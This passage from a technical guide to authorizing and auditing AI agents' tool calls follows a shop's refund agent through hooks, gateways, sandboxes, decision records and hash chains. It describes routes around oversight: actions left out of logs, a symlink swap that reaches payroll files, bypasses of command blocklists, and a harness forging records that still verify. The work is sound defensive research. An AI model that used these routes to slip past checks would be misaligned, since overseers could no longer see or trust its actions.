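| Kernel control (ActPlane) | None | 7 checked |

A kernel control could in principle have checked the tool calls, but ActPlane missed all of them because it monitors only certain kinds of event. ActPlane and a hook together would have checked all but one of the 15 actions, a type of network message that ActPlane doesn't monitor.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining checks outside the kernel adds detail but not coverage. This was true of the permission check and gateway they combined, but by their predictions, a hook and a network block together would deal with six paths, one more than the hook alone. No combination outside the kernel reaches the five paths in the last two rows of the first table.

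The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of that table is still a prediction. "Checked" means only that the control made a decision, right or wrong. But even limited measurement can correct a supplier's claim. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws its developer's claim that a kernel-level gateway covered all of 123 paths, after a new test found 59 paths and showed that the gateway covered 43 of them.

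### A complete log of decisions can omit actions

If `report.py` deletes files, the deletions may not appear in the hook's log, even if the log contains every decision the hook made. The log is a complete record of the agent's actions only if every action has to pass the check.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March, and the agent's log lists three emails, all approved. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a fourth email without approval and left it out, so an auditor who has only that log cannot confirm the claim. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. A mail gateway outside the agent's control would record the fourth email, provided every email had to go through it.

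The shop can compare its decision log with the payment service's list of refunds. A refund without a matching decision means the agent bypassed the check, the system lost a record, or someone else used the account.

For some actions, no independent record is complete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, uses the overlap between incomplete records to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Suppose an agent's logs contain 90 file changes. A comparison of the files before and after the job shows 60 changes, and 54 of those, or 90 percent, are also in the logs. If the logs caught the same share of all changes, there were about 100, and about four appear in neither record.

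In Theodoro's main test, logging crashes destroyed some of the records. The estimate's 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Counting the 23 runs excluded for technical faults as failures lowers the success rate to just under 90 percent. Without a record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In a separate simulation, the method became less reliable when the logs recorded a script with many actions as a single call, and the results did not show the problem. An auditor therefore has to know which paths the logs cover before trusting the estimate.

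### When the name stays the same but the object changes

A call that passes the check can still affect something the check never examined, because rules usually refer to objects by name and another program may determine later which object a name refers to. For example, an agent allowed to read return forms but not payroll files could still read a payroll file if the other program resolves a return form's name to that file.

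1. The agent asks to read `/shop/returns/7731/summary.pdf`. The path is inside `/shop/returns`, so the check allows it.
2. Before the system opens the file, another program replaces the folder `7731` with a symbolic link, a pointer that leads to `/shop/payroll`.
3. The system opens the approved path, follows the link and reads `/shop/payroll/summary.pdf`.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The earlier refund to "the customer's default account" has the same weakness. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a set of 66 agent tasks to study such problems. Its three defences together, including monitoring for changes, reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12 to 8 percent.

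*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a stricter system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC). The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker. The broker finds the file that a path leads to, records its inode number, and applies the rules to that file. The inode number identifies the file itself rather than its name. When the broker opens the file, it follows the path one folder at a time, refuses any link, and compares the inode number with the one it recorded. In the example, it would stop at folder `7731`.

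ZTAC also prevents programs started by the agent from leaving other programs running, which could otherwise swap a folder during a later request. The swap worked in all ten trials without either protection, but never with at least one in place.

Commey tried 74 scripted attacks on several setups. A list of permitted tools and commands let 66 succeed, and adding a sandbox like those in commercial coding agents reduced this to 56. ZTAC let two succeed and held 14 for a person to review. Both successful attacks hid a secret in data sent to a permitted address, and checking objects cannot prevent this. When ZTAC ran without the sandbox around the agent, 12 attacks succeeded, ten of them by bypassing the broker.

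While building and testing ZTAC, Commey found eight flaws, seven of which were themselves mismatches between a name and an object. One let an agent use an approval for one file to read another. Commey wrote both the system and the attacks, so other attackers may find more flaws. ZTAC also blocks some legitimate work. It completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer jobs, partly because the programs it runs cannot start others.

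*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test sandboxes and access rules against each other on the same benchmark. One of those papers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands and found ways around 69 to 99 percent of them, depending on the kind of bypass.

A tool can also change while its name stays the same. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that stores a hash of each tool's description when someone approves the tool, so it can detect later edits to the description. But a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its description. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service.

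### Using several checks

No single position covers everything, so Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers. The shop could use a hook to compare calls with the task, a gateway to apply the refund limit and hold the credentials, a sandbox to contain scripts, and the payment service to check the order. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise presents its gateway as an addition to the receiving service's own authorization.

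Restrictions can get lost between layers. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a policy lets an agent send a summary only to Alice, but the agent's credential says only that it may send mail, so the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives the effects those controls allow, and α translates them into the policy's terms. Each translated effect must be in ⟦P⟧, the set of effects the policy permits. The policy does not permit mail to Bob, so some layer has to check the recipient.

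Checking an action usually adds little delay compared with the model's own response time, which Zheng and colleagues put at 2 to 10 seconds per turn. Microsoft reports that evaluating typical policies takes less than a millisecond. ZTAC takes about 4 milliseconds for a simple request, mostly to save a record that prevents anyone from replaying the request. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9 percent and a demanding software build by up to 8.4 percent. Queues may matter more. ZTAC's broker handles one request at a time, so a long-running program holds up every other agent.

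Wrong refusals also add up. If three layers each refuse 2 percent of legitimate calls, and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse about 6 percent (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059).

Layers can also conflict. If the shop raises its refund limit to 600 dollars at the gateway but not in the hook, the hook still blocks a 550-dollar refund. Commey reduces such conflicts by generating the broker's and the sandbox's rules from the same policy. Some differences are deliberate. If an agent asks the broker to change a sensitive settings file, the request waits for a person, but if a script tries the same change, the sandbox blocks it immediately.

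If a lower layer refuses an action without explanation, the agent may not have enough information to choose its next step. When ActPlane returned only a generic error, agents went on to comply after 31 percent of detected violations. The figure was 98 percent when ActPlane named the broken rule and suggested a correction.

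## Keeping the decision separate from the logging

The response to an agent's request should also distinguish a refusal under a rule from a fault. Suppose the disk holding the shop's decision log fills up just as the agent asks to refund 450 dollars. The refund is within the limit, but the same code checks the limit and writes the log, and it returns "deny" when the write fails. The agent then wrongly tells the customer that the shop's rules forbid the refund. The shop can prevent this by separating the code that decides from the code that records.

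### Decide, record, release

The decision can be a pure function, meaning that its result depends only on its inputs and that running it changes nothing else:

answer = decide(call, policy, facts)

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) defines authorization for agents as a function that takes the action in a standard form, the policy and the relevant state of the system, and returns permit, deny or defer. Defer suspends the action until, for example, a person approves it. Fatmi recommends that the function make no network requests and change no stored data while it runs, so the program has to collect the facts beforehand. These include the current time, if a rule depends on office hours, and Dana's approval of a refund. When Dana approves, the program runs `decide` again with the approval included rather than releasing the refund directly.

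The idea is older than AI agents. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for access policies, requires the decision point to behave as if no fact can change during an evaluation. Otherwise, if a colleague refunded the order halfway through, one rule might use the old total and another the new one.

A separate component, the recorder, stores the result, and the enforcement point then releases the call:

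```
facts  = read_facts(call)                     # fails if the order database is down
answer = decide(call, policy, facts)          # fails if a rule contains a bug
record(call, policy.version, facts, answer)   # fails if the disk is full
if answer == "allow":
    release(call)                             # fails if the payment service times out
```

In this version, an error on any line stops the program, and each error leaves the shop in a different position.

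| Step that fails | Do the rules allow the refund? | Is there a record? | Has the money moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_facts` | Unknown | No | No |
| `decide` | Unknown | No | No |
| `record` | Yes, if the answer was "allow" | Probably not | No |
| `release` | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The shop might let some calls proceed without a record, such as order lookups, and it could make that choice without changing `decide`.

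Fatmi updates running totals only after a permit, based on what the action did, so two simultaneous refunds could both pass against the old total, like the three transfers in the earlier example. One remedy is for `record` to use a single database transaction to check that the total is still the one `decide` used and add the new refund to it. If the total has changed, the program rereads the facts and decides again.

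### When the policy code writes the log

Here is a version of the refund check that mixes the two jobs:

```python
def decide(call):
    try:
        write_log(call)
        if call.amount > 500:
            return "ask"
        return "allow"
    except Exception:
        return "deny"
```

The last two lines catch every error, including a full disk. While the disk is full, the function denies every refund, even those that should go to Dana. Staff who notice the rise in denials will probably start by checking the rules, and the agent may drop a request that would have succeeded a minute later.

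A developer who wants to keep the shop running might change the last line to return "allow". If the disk were full, the function would then approve a refund of 5,000 dollars, because `write_log` fails before the code checks the amount. Moving the log call below the check does not fully fix this, because the error handler would still return "allow" if the check itself failed, for example because the amount was missing.

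Ignoring only the logging error is less dangerous because the limit still applies, but the 450-dollar refund goes out without a record and nobody finds out. An attacker who can fill the disk, perhaps by sending very long messages, can also choose when the records stop.

The decision point that Shaw studied reports faults separately from denials. It saves the record before it builds the reply. If any step fails, including the save, it returns HTTP status 503, "service unavailable", with no decision. The client library can retry after a 503 but treats a denial as final.

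A system can also use "deny" for faults if it labels them. In the banking contest run by Uchibeke, 173 of the 2,419 denials carried the code `oap.evaluation_error` because the requests were malformed, and an operator can filter these out. Fatmi also treats a failed evaluation as a denial, but the standard record in Faramesh has no field for the reason. An auditor with only that record would need to repeat the evaluation to learn whether a rule or a fault caused the denial.

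### Replaying and testing decisions

If the shop keeps the inputs of each decision, it can run `decide` on them again without issuing any refunds. The old policy should give the recorded answers again, while a new policy shows which past decisions would change. Before lowering its limit to 300 dollars, the shop could test the new limit on last month's refunds, whereas the log-only mode described earlier needs new traffic.

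Fatmi describes both uses and notes that the agent's model does not have to run again. Faramesh's standard record identifies the policy version but contains only hashes of the action and the facts. Nobody can recover the facts from a hash, so the shop also has to store the originals.

Replay is harder if the policy fetches data while it runs. Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine that evaluates Rego rules, allows this, and a rule that contacts another service may get a different reply next month. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, the engine can save these replies in the log entry for replay. But if they make the entry too large to upload, OPA drops them and keeps the rest. OPA can also erase sensitive inputs from an entry before uploading it. If a rule compares customer names and the log omits them, the shop cannot replay that decision from the log alone.

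Separate code is easier to test because a test of `decide` needs only an invented call and invented facts, not a database. Another test can use a fake recorder that always fails and check that no refund reaches the payment service. With the mixed function above, every test of the refund limit also needs a working log.

The shop can also change how it stores records without editing its rules. For example, Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* lists settings for holding log entries in memory or on disk in Enterprise OPA, a commercial version of the engine.

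### Incomplete reports and permission

Xu and Tan (2026) tested a related separation in a personalized service in *Who May Release, Who Must Repair*. In their example, one component of a music service ranks songs and reports which data it used. Another checks whether the listener permitted the use of that data, then delivers the ranking. The report may omit an input that the listener permitted. The delivering component keeps its own receipts for the inputs, so it can check permission without relying on the report.

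The researchers generated 1,008 cases, including 216 pairs that differed only in whether the report listed a particular input. The permission decision was the same within every pair. They also tried a design that treated an incomplete report as a lack of permission. It withheld 28 of the 56 results that their own design released, although the listener had permitted every input.

The service owner can still require a complete report before delivery. Under that setting, Xu and Tan's design held back another 28 permitted results, but it recorded the incomplete report as the reason. The shop could likewise hold back a refund that the rules allow but the recorder cannot save, and give the missing record as the reason.

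The researchers chose the mix of cases, so the 28 withheld results do not measure how often a real service would refuse permitted work. All the implementations followed the same rules, and none involved an AI agent or a failed log write. The result is evidence that programmers can build the separation consistently, but it is not evidence that the separation withstands real faults.

### Logging as an obligation

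In XACML, a policy author can require a record without making logging part of the access rule. The author attaches an obligation, which is an operation that the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision:

```xml
<ObligationExpression
    ObligationId="shop:record-decision"
    FulfillOn="Permit"/>
```

For a 450-dollar refund, the process is as follows.

1. The decision point evaluates the rule and gets "Permit".
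2. It returns "Permit" together with the obligation.
3. The enforcement point tries to write the record.
4. If the write succeeds, the enforcement point releases the refund. If the write fails, it refuses the refund, but the decision is still "Permit".

When a permit decision comes with obligations, the OASIS standard allows access only if the enforcement point understands them and "can and will discharge" them. The standard describes three kinds of enforcement point, which differ mainly in how they treat answers other than permit or deny. "Indeterminate" means the decision point could not decide, and "NotApplicable" means no policy covers the request.

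| Kind of enforcement point | "Indeterminate" or "NotApplicable" | "Permit", but the record cannot be written |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Undefined | Refuse |
| Deny-biased | Refuse | Refuse |
| Permit-biased | Allow | Not clearly specified |

An organization that also wants records of refusals can attach a logging obligation to "Deny", but this is safe only with a deny-biased enforcement point. The other two kinds of enforcement point are supposed to deny access only if they can carry out the obligations attached to the denial. Read literally, this rule means that a full disk could stop them from refusing access by preventing the log entry.

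OASIS defines no standard obligations, so the policy author and the developer of the enforcement point must agree on what `record-decision` means. Unless they specify a durable write, the developer might keep the record only in memory. The decision point also returns no obligations with "Indeterminate" or "NotApplicable", so the enforcement point needs its own way to record those results.

An obligation can change the decision. Suppose the record must include the customer's email address, which the refund rule does not need. If the decision point gets an error when it looks up the address, the whole policy becomes "Indeterminate", and a deny-biased enforcement point refuses a refund that the rule allowed. The shop can reduce this risk by passing only facts that the rule already uses and letting the recorder add the rest.

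OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML that no longer depends on XML, still requires the enforcement point to refuse access unless it can carry out the obligations.

### Where current systems write the record

XACML leaves it to the enforcement point to record decisions, but in many systems for agents, the decision point or its service writes the record. These systems differ in whether they finish writing the record before returning the decision.

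| Design | When it saves the record | If the save fails |
|---|---|---|
| XACML with a logging obligation | Before access | The enforcement point refuses access |
| Shaw's decision point | Before answering | The client gets an error instead of a decision |
| Faramesh | As part of the decision process | The design relies on its trusted components to prevent this |
| Open Agent Passport, reference system | After answering | The call may already have run |
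| Open Policy Agent | In batches, separately from the answer | The engine tries again later, but may lose entries |

Faramesh's log contains only decisions, not tool calls or their effects. Fatmi argues that a log of effects cannot distinguish a refund that the policy allowed from one that went out because the check failed. In a test on a single developer workstation with a local log, the median decision took 2.2 milliseconds, including about 0.7 milliseconds to save the record. Decisions could take longer with a remote database.

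The Open Agent Passport (OAP) uses one function to produce both the decision and a signed log entry. Deciding and logging can still be separate, because the entry is only a value until something stores it. An enforcement point could store the entry before releasing the call. Uchibeke's reference system, however, stores it only after answering, which takes about 9 milliseconds.

If storing the signed entry fails, all five of OAP's stated properties can still hold, because auditability requires only that the entry be signed. If the signing fails, the function cannot return the required entry, and the fail-closed property does not mention this case. An organization that adopts the design should specify what happens in each case.

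OPA separates the decision from the log most fully. It collects log entries in a buffer and uploads them periodically. If the log server rejects a batch, OPA keeps the batch and waits longer before trying again, so a full disk on that server does not cause a refund to be denied. However, *package logs*, the documentation of OPA's logging code, describes the buffer as in-memory, so a crash can lose entries that are waiting for upload.

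Open Policy Agent (OPA) deliberately leaves some decisions out of its log. It drops entries that exceed a configured rate limit, and administrators can write rules that exclude others. One example rule excludes every allowed request of a certain kind. Such a rule might suit routine lookups, but for refunds it would remove the entries an auditor most needs. OPA puts the same identifier in its reply and in the log entry. If the enforcement point saves that identifier with each refund, the shop can search for refunds whose log entries are missing.

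### When the record and the action disagree

When separate components make and record a decision, the record can describe a different decision from the one the system enforced. Suppose the shop replaces version 12 of its policy with version 13 just after `decide` has run. A recorder that looks up the current version would wrongly attribute the decision to version 13. In the pseudocode, the program avoids this by passing `record` the version, facts and answer it has already used.

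The decision point in Shaw's study has two policy engines, OPA and a Python program, which could also begin to give different results. The decision point checks that both have the same policy version, runs both on every request, and returns an error unless their results match for every rule. This can expose a bug in one engine, but not a badly written rule that both apply in the same way. A fault in either engine also stops all decisions.

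The enforcement point might also release something other than the recorded action. Faramesh addresses this with a signed permit that contains a hash of the action, much like the hash that ties Dana's approval to one refund. The tool must refuse any call that does not match its permit. Fatmi tried 10,000 times to reuse a permit for a different action and never succeeded. But in normal operation, 0.07 percent of attempts led to executions without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. A shop would still need to compare its permits with what the payment service did.

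Sometimes the policy's decision and the decision that takes effect differ intentionally. Shaw's system has an observation mode in which calls run even if the policy would deny them. For such a call, the record shows "deny" as the policy's decision and "allow" as the decision that took effect. A record with only one of these fields would be wrong about either the policy or the action.

Making and recording the decision in one function, as OAP does, helps keep the decision and the record consistent. But another program still has to receive the decision and act on it. In Shaw's fault tests, 4,548 recorded decisions reached the client after it had stopped waiting at its two-second deadline. A combined function would not have prevented this, because the records already matched the decisions. If the client refuses calls when no decision arrives in time, the log can show "allow" for a refund that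 the agent never issued.

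## What the audit record must contain and what it can prove

A useful audit record holds enough to repeat the decision, including the policy and the order facts that `decide` used. When an auditor reviews a refund months later, the shop may have changed its policy, and the order database will show only current facts.

### Fields of a decision record

Suppose Dana approved the 900-dollar refund. The record of the final decision might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

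```json
{
  "record_id": "dec-20418",
  "operation_id": "refund-7731-1",
  "time": "2026-12-05T11:58:04Z",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "dana",
  "customer": "hmac:5c1e...",
  "tool": "refund",
  "arguments_hash": "sha256:9b40...",
  "policy": { "version": 12, "hash": "sha256:e07a..." },
  "facts_used": { "amount": 900, "owner_matches": true, "already_refunded": 0 },
  "facts_unavailable": ["return_parcel_scan"],
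  "answer": "allow",
  "approval": { "by": "dana", "request": "dec-20411" },
  "prev_hash": "sha256:71fd..."
}
```

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| `agent`, `on_behalf_of` | Whose authority the agent used |
| `tool`, `arguments_hash` | Whether the decision covered this exact refund |
| `policy` | Which rules applied |
| `facts_used`, `facts_unavailable` | Whether those rules justified the answer, given what the system knew |
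| `approval` | Who approved the refund, and which request they saw |
| `time` | Whether the limit, the token and the approval were in force |
| `operation_id` | Which payment belongs to this decision |
| `prev_hash` | Whether someone has changed the previous record |

The parcel scan appears under `facts_unavailable` because the warehouse system was down. The refund rule did not need the scan, but an auditor may want to know that nobody could check whether the customer had returned the machine.

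Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can determine from the log, however long, whether the agent complied. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a monitor run over existing agent logs wrongly flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

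Proposed formats do not always require these fields. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, makes eleven fields mandatory, including the time, the agent and the outcome. In the March version, the policy field is optional, and no mandatory field identifies the person whose authority the agent used.

Many systems also record only the actions that ran. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) argues that the decision point should sign and keep a record of every decision, including refusals. If the shop kept no record of refusing a 900-dollar refund, two later refunds of 450 dollars on the same order might look routine. The paper also recommends creating a record when a waiting period begins. If the shop recorded only Dana's answers, a request she never saw would leave no trace.

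### Recording the policy that applied

A version number does not fully identify a policy, because someone can edit the file without changing the number. A hash of the policy text reveals such an edit, but the organization also has to keep the text.

CATP, an open-source tool that checks the actions of two coding agents, stores the policy hash when it makes a decision (Zhou, *CATP*, 2026).

1. A hook receives the tool call, converts it to a standard form and loads the policy.
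2. The hook evaluates the call.
3. It saves the full action and a log entry. The entry contains the answer, a hash of the policy, a hash of the action and the hash of the previous entry.
4. Only after the save succeeds does the hook return permission.
5. If someone later needs proof of the decision, CATP issues a signed receipt, using the hashes stored in the entry.

The last step matters because the policy may have changed by then, and a program that looked up the current policy would name the wrong one, as in the earlier example of versions 12 and 13. In Zhou's tests, CATP refused to issue a receipt against a replaced policy file. For the same reason, B calls for each record to state when it was signed. A signature made at decision time covers what the system decided, while one made when an auditor asks for the record covers only what the log contains at that point.

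A statement can be false even if its signature is valid. Zhou signed receipts with details, such as the answer or the time, that did not match the log entries they cited. CATP's verifier initially accepted five kinds of mismatch because it did not compare those fields with the log entry. After a correction, it rejected all five.

Other errors occur before the hash is computed. One part of CATP joined a command's arguments with spaces, so a command with the single argument "a b" produced the same record as one with the separate arguments "a" and "b". The two commands print different text, but an auditor could not tell from the record which one the agent had requested.

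On Zhou's test computer, checking the policy and saving the record added a median of about 85 milliseconds per call.

### Checking a three-record chain by hand

In Sharif's format, the formula for the hash chain is:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS is a standard way to write out a record so that the same content always gives the same bytes. SHA-256 turns those bytes into a 256-bit number, written as 64 hex characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its `prev_hash` is null.

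SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a much weaker hash. It multiplies the record's `prev_hash` by 10, adds the refund amount, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Null counts as zero.

| Record | Refund in dollars | Stored `prev_hash` | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | null | 110 leaves **13** |
| 2 | 450 | 13 | 130 + 450 = 580 leaves **95** |
| 3 | 80 | 95 | 950 + 80 = 1,030 leaves **60** |

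To verify the chain, an auditor recalculates each hash and compares it with the next record.

1. Record 1 has no `prev_hash`, as required.
2. The hash of record 1 is 13, and record 2 contains 13.
3. The hash of record 2 is 95, and record 3 contains 95.

Suppose someone changes the second refund from 450 to 45 dollars. The hash of record 2 becomes 78 (130 + 45 = 175, which leaves 78), but record 3 still contains the old hash, 95, so the check fails.

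The weak hash would miss a change from 450 to 547 dollars, because both amounts hash to 95. With SHA-256, finding a second record with the same hash is infeasible in practice. But SHA-256 does not stop someone who can rewrite the whole log from hiding a change. In this example, after changing the refund to 45 dollars, that person could replace the 95 in record 3 with 78, and the chain would verify again.

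### When the newest records are missing

If a crash or a person removes record 3, the last in the chain, records 1 and 2 still verify because no remaining record contains the hash of record 2. Someone could also change the amount in record 3 without breaking the chain, because no later record contains its hash.

The shop can detect these changes if someone outside the system keeps a checkpoint containing the log's record count, 3, and its last hash, 60. Deleting record 3 makes the count wrong, and the rewritten chain ends with a hash of 84. A signature shows who issued the checkpoint, but a signed checkpoint stored only beside the log gives little protection, because whoever deletes the records can delete the checkpoint too.

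A checkpoint covers only the log entries written before it. Zhou tested a 600-entry log with outside checkpoints at entries 200 and 400.

| Entries left after deletion | Check of the chain alone | Check against the outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | Passes | Passes |
| 350 | Passes | Detects the loss |

The newest 200 entries could therefore have disappeared unnoticed. The shop can shorten this gap by sending out a checkpoint after every large refund and every few minutes for routine lookups. CATP prepares checkpoints of about 190 bytes, but the shop would have to arrange to publish them regularly.

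*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes registering important records with a transparency log. This is an append-only register that issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. The log's operator can be independent of the shop.

Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record. If that record is missing, the session may still be running, or something may have cut the log short. But each session has its own chain, so deleting a whole session does not break the other chains. The shop would need a separate list of sessions to notice the deletion.

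### Which claims the records can support

Earlier, the example of a firm whose agent logged three approved emails showed that a complete-looking log can omit an action. Zhao goes further and sets out what a firm must specify before anyone can check a claim like "a person approves every external email":

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them
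- the rule for reaching a verdict

The firm's claim then narrows to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Policy P-7, version 3, requires a person to approve each email's recipient and attachment through the authorization server before the agent sends it.

The verdict on the whole claim can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao illustrates this with invented records for four emails. The agent's log lists three, and the mail gateway lists all four.

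| Email | What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | The agent's log, the authorization server and the mail gateway agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came first | Complied |
| Second | The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | Violated the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
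| Fourth | The gateway has a delivery that is missing from the agent's signed log, and the server has no matching approval | Undecidable |

The fourth email looks like a violation, but a person could have sent it from the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor might have been able to tell whether the agent sent it.

The second email is enough to contradict the claim, but Zhao proves that supporting it requires three conditions. Independent records must be able to reveal any action that broke the policy, and they must show that a person approved each action with its actual arguments. The auditor also needs evidence that the log is complete, which hash chains and signatures cannot provide.

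The proofs depend on independent records being accurate and on the agent never inventing actions, though it may omit some. Even if these assumptions hold, the records do not show what the approver understood.

Matching records also do not prove which event came first. If the shop's decision log and the payment service's records both show a 450-dollar refund, the shop could still have paid before writing the approval. In B's solution, the decision point creates an unpredictable, single-use value with each approval. The payment service refuses to pay without that value and stores it with the payment, so the payment cannot have come first. The value also needs an expiry time, or the agent could use an approval long after the facts have changed.

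### Why the agent should not keep its own record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes false records when the program writing the log is at fault. That program is usually the harness, which also runs the agent's tool calls. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed correct hashes of the false records.

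Logs can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the logs lacked tool calls that the model had requested, and nothing in them showed that calls were missing.

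Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and had three AI models judge both versions. The models flagged between 49 and 85 percent of the altered logs, but the model that flagged 85 percent also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

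Comparing the harness's log with a second log kept outside the harness worked much better. The second log recorded the messages between the harness and the model and the programs that the agent started. In a test with comparison rules fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. This casts doubt on a survey in which 49 percent of organisations said they could audit every agent action. An organisation that relies on a framework's own log can audit only the actions in that log and may not know which actions are missing.

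The recorder should therefore be outside the agent's control. At the shop, the gateway can write decision records to a store that the agent cannot change, and the payment service's list of refunds can serve as the second record.

This protects the shop from its agent's errors but does not protect outsiders from the shop. Zhao's proofs treat an agent and the team that runs it as one party. A regulator who doubts the shop needs a record from someone else, such as the customer's bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz also require the auditing service to be independent of the agent, and they accept that their design fails if the operators of all its parts collude.

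### What to hash, separate or leave out

The more an auditor can reconstruct, the more the log may reveal about customers. A support chat can contain a home address, a photo of someone's kitchen and an account number. The shop could divide the data like this:

| Data | In the decision record | Where the full data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Keyed hash | Customer database |
| Arguments of the call, including the account to pay | Keyed hash | Encrypted store |
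| Chat messages and photos | Hash and a pointer | Store with restricted access |
| Passwords and access tokens | Nothing | Nowhere in the logs |
| Amount, policy version, answer | Plain text | – |

An ordinary hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. An amount up to 500 dollars has only 50,000 possible values in cents, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this unless the attacker has the secret key used to compute it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using keyed hashes for identifiers and keeping full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

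Keeping the text separate also helps when a customer asks the shop to delete personal data. Deleting a record from the middle of a hash chain would break the chain, but if the chain contains only a hash of the chat, the shop can delete the chat itself and the chain still verifies. For data inside the chain, Sharif proposes a tombstone, a record that replaces the deleted content and preserves the chain. In either case, the shop may no longer be able to repeat the decision, so it should delete the data only after any dispute or legal retention period is over.

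Removing too much from a log can make it useless for audits. Zhao notes that the minimum audit fields in the IETF's workload identity draft include the action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. With only those fields, an auditor could not check whether an approval covered the person who received the email.

Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering even a bare hash of a record with an outside service reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. An identifier shared across services can also let each service follow the same customer. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the shared one so that only a chosen auditor can read it.

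Access to the log should depend on a person's job. Dana needs to know why the system refused a refund, but not what the customer wrote last year. An auditor may need the full arguments for a sample of refunds. The agent should have no general access, because the log contains other customers' data and may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a message.

### Legal duties and draft standards

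Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be built so that it can log events automatically for as long as it is in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

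An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Older documents, including the March version of Sharif's draft, still give the old date of August 2026. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decides on personal loans, like the one in Arslan's test, probably is.

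Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. More detailed standards were still pending in September 2026, when ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

The IETF has three relevant drafts from individual authors.

| Draft | Latest revision | What it proposes |
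|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | 01, 7 September 2026 | Linked records of conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission |
| Sharif | 01, 19 August 2026 | A common log format with a hash chain |
| B | 00, 13 August 2026 | Signed records of every decision, including refusals |

None of the three is an IETF standard, and all expire in February or March 2027 unless their authors renew them. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session to form a working group that would develop a common record format and a way to link records across services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026.

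## What to do when the record cannot be written

No record format helps if the system cannot save the record. Suppose a customer asks for a $450 refund and the rules allow it, but the database that stores the decisions has just stopped working. The shop can delay the refund or issue it without a record.

### Verdict, answer and action

When the record cannot be written, the policy's verdict on the call, the answer the caller receives, and whether the call runs can vary separately. Some designs give the caller the same answer for a policy refusal and a failure to write the record. AegisAgent, a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, feeds its audit pipeline through an in-memory queue. According to its *Fail-closed behavior guide*, when that queue is full, the gateway returns "deny" for any call that is high-risk or changes something, even if the policy allows it. Its *Runtime authorization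 API* defines "deny" as "never execute", so a full queue looks like a policy refusal unless the caller notices the marker `audit_writer_unavailable` in the response.

When the decision point that Shaw studied returns a 503 error instead of a decision, the client library follows a setting called the fail mode. Under `closed`, it refuses the call. Under `open_with_alert`, it runs the call and notes that it did so without a decision.

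| Design | Policy's verdict on the refund | Answer | Does the refund run? |
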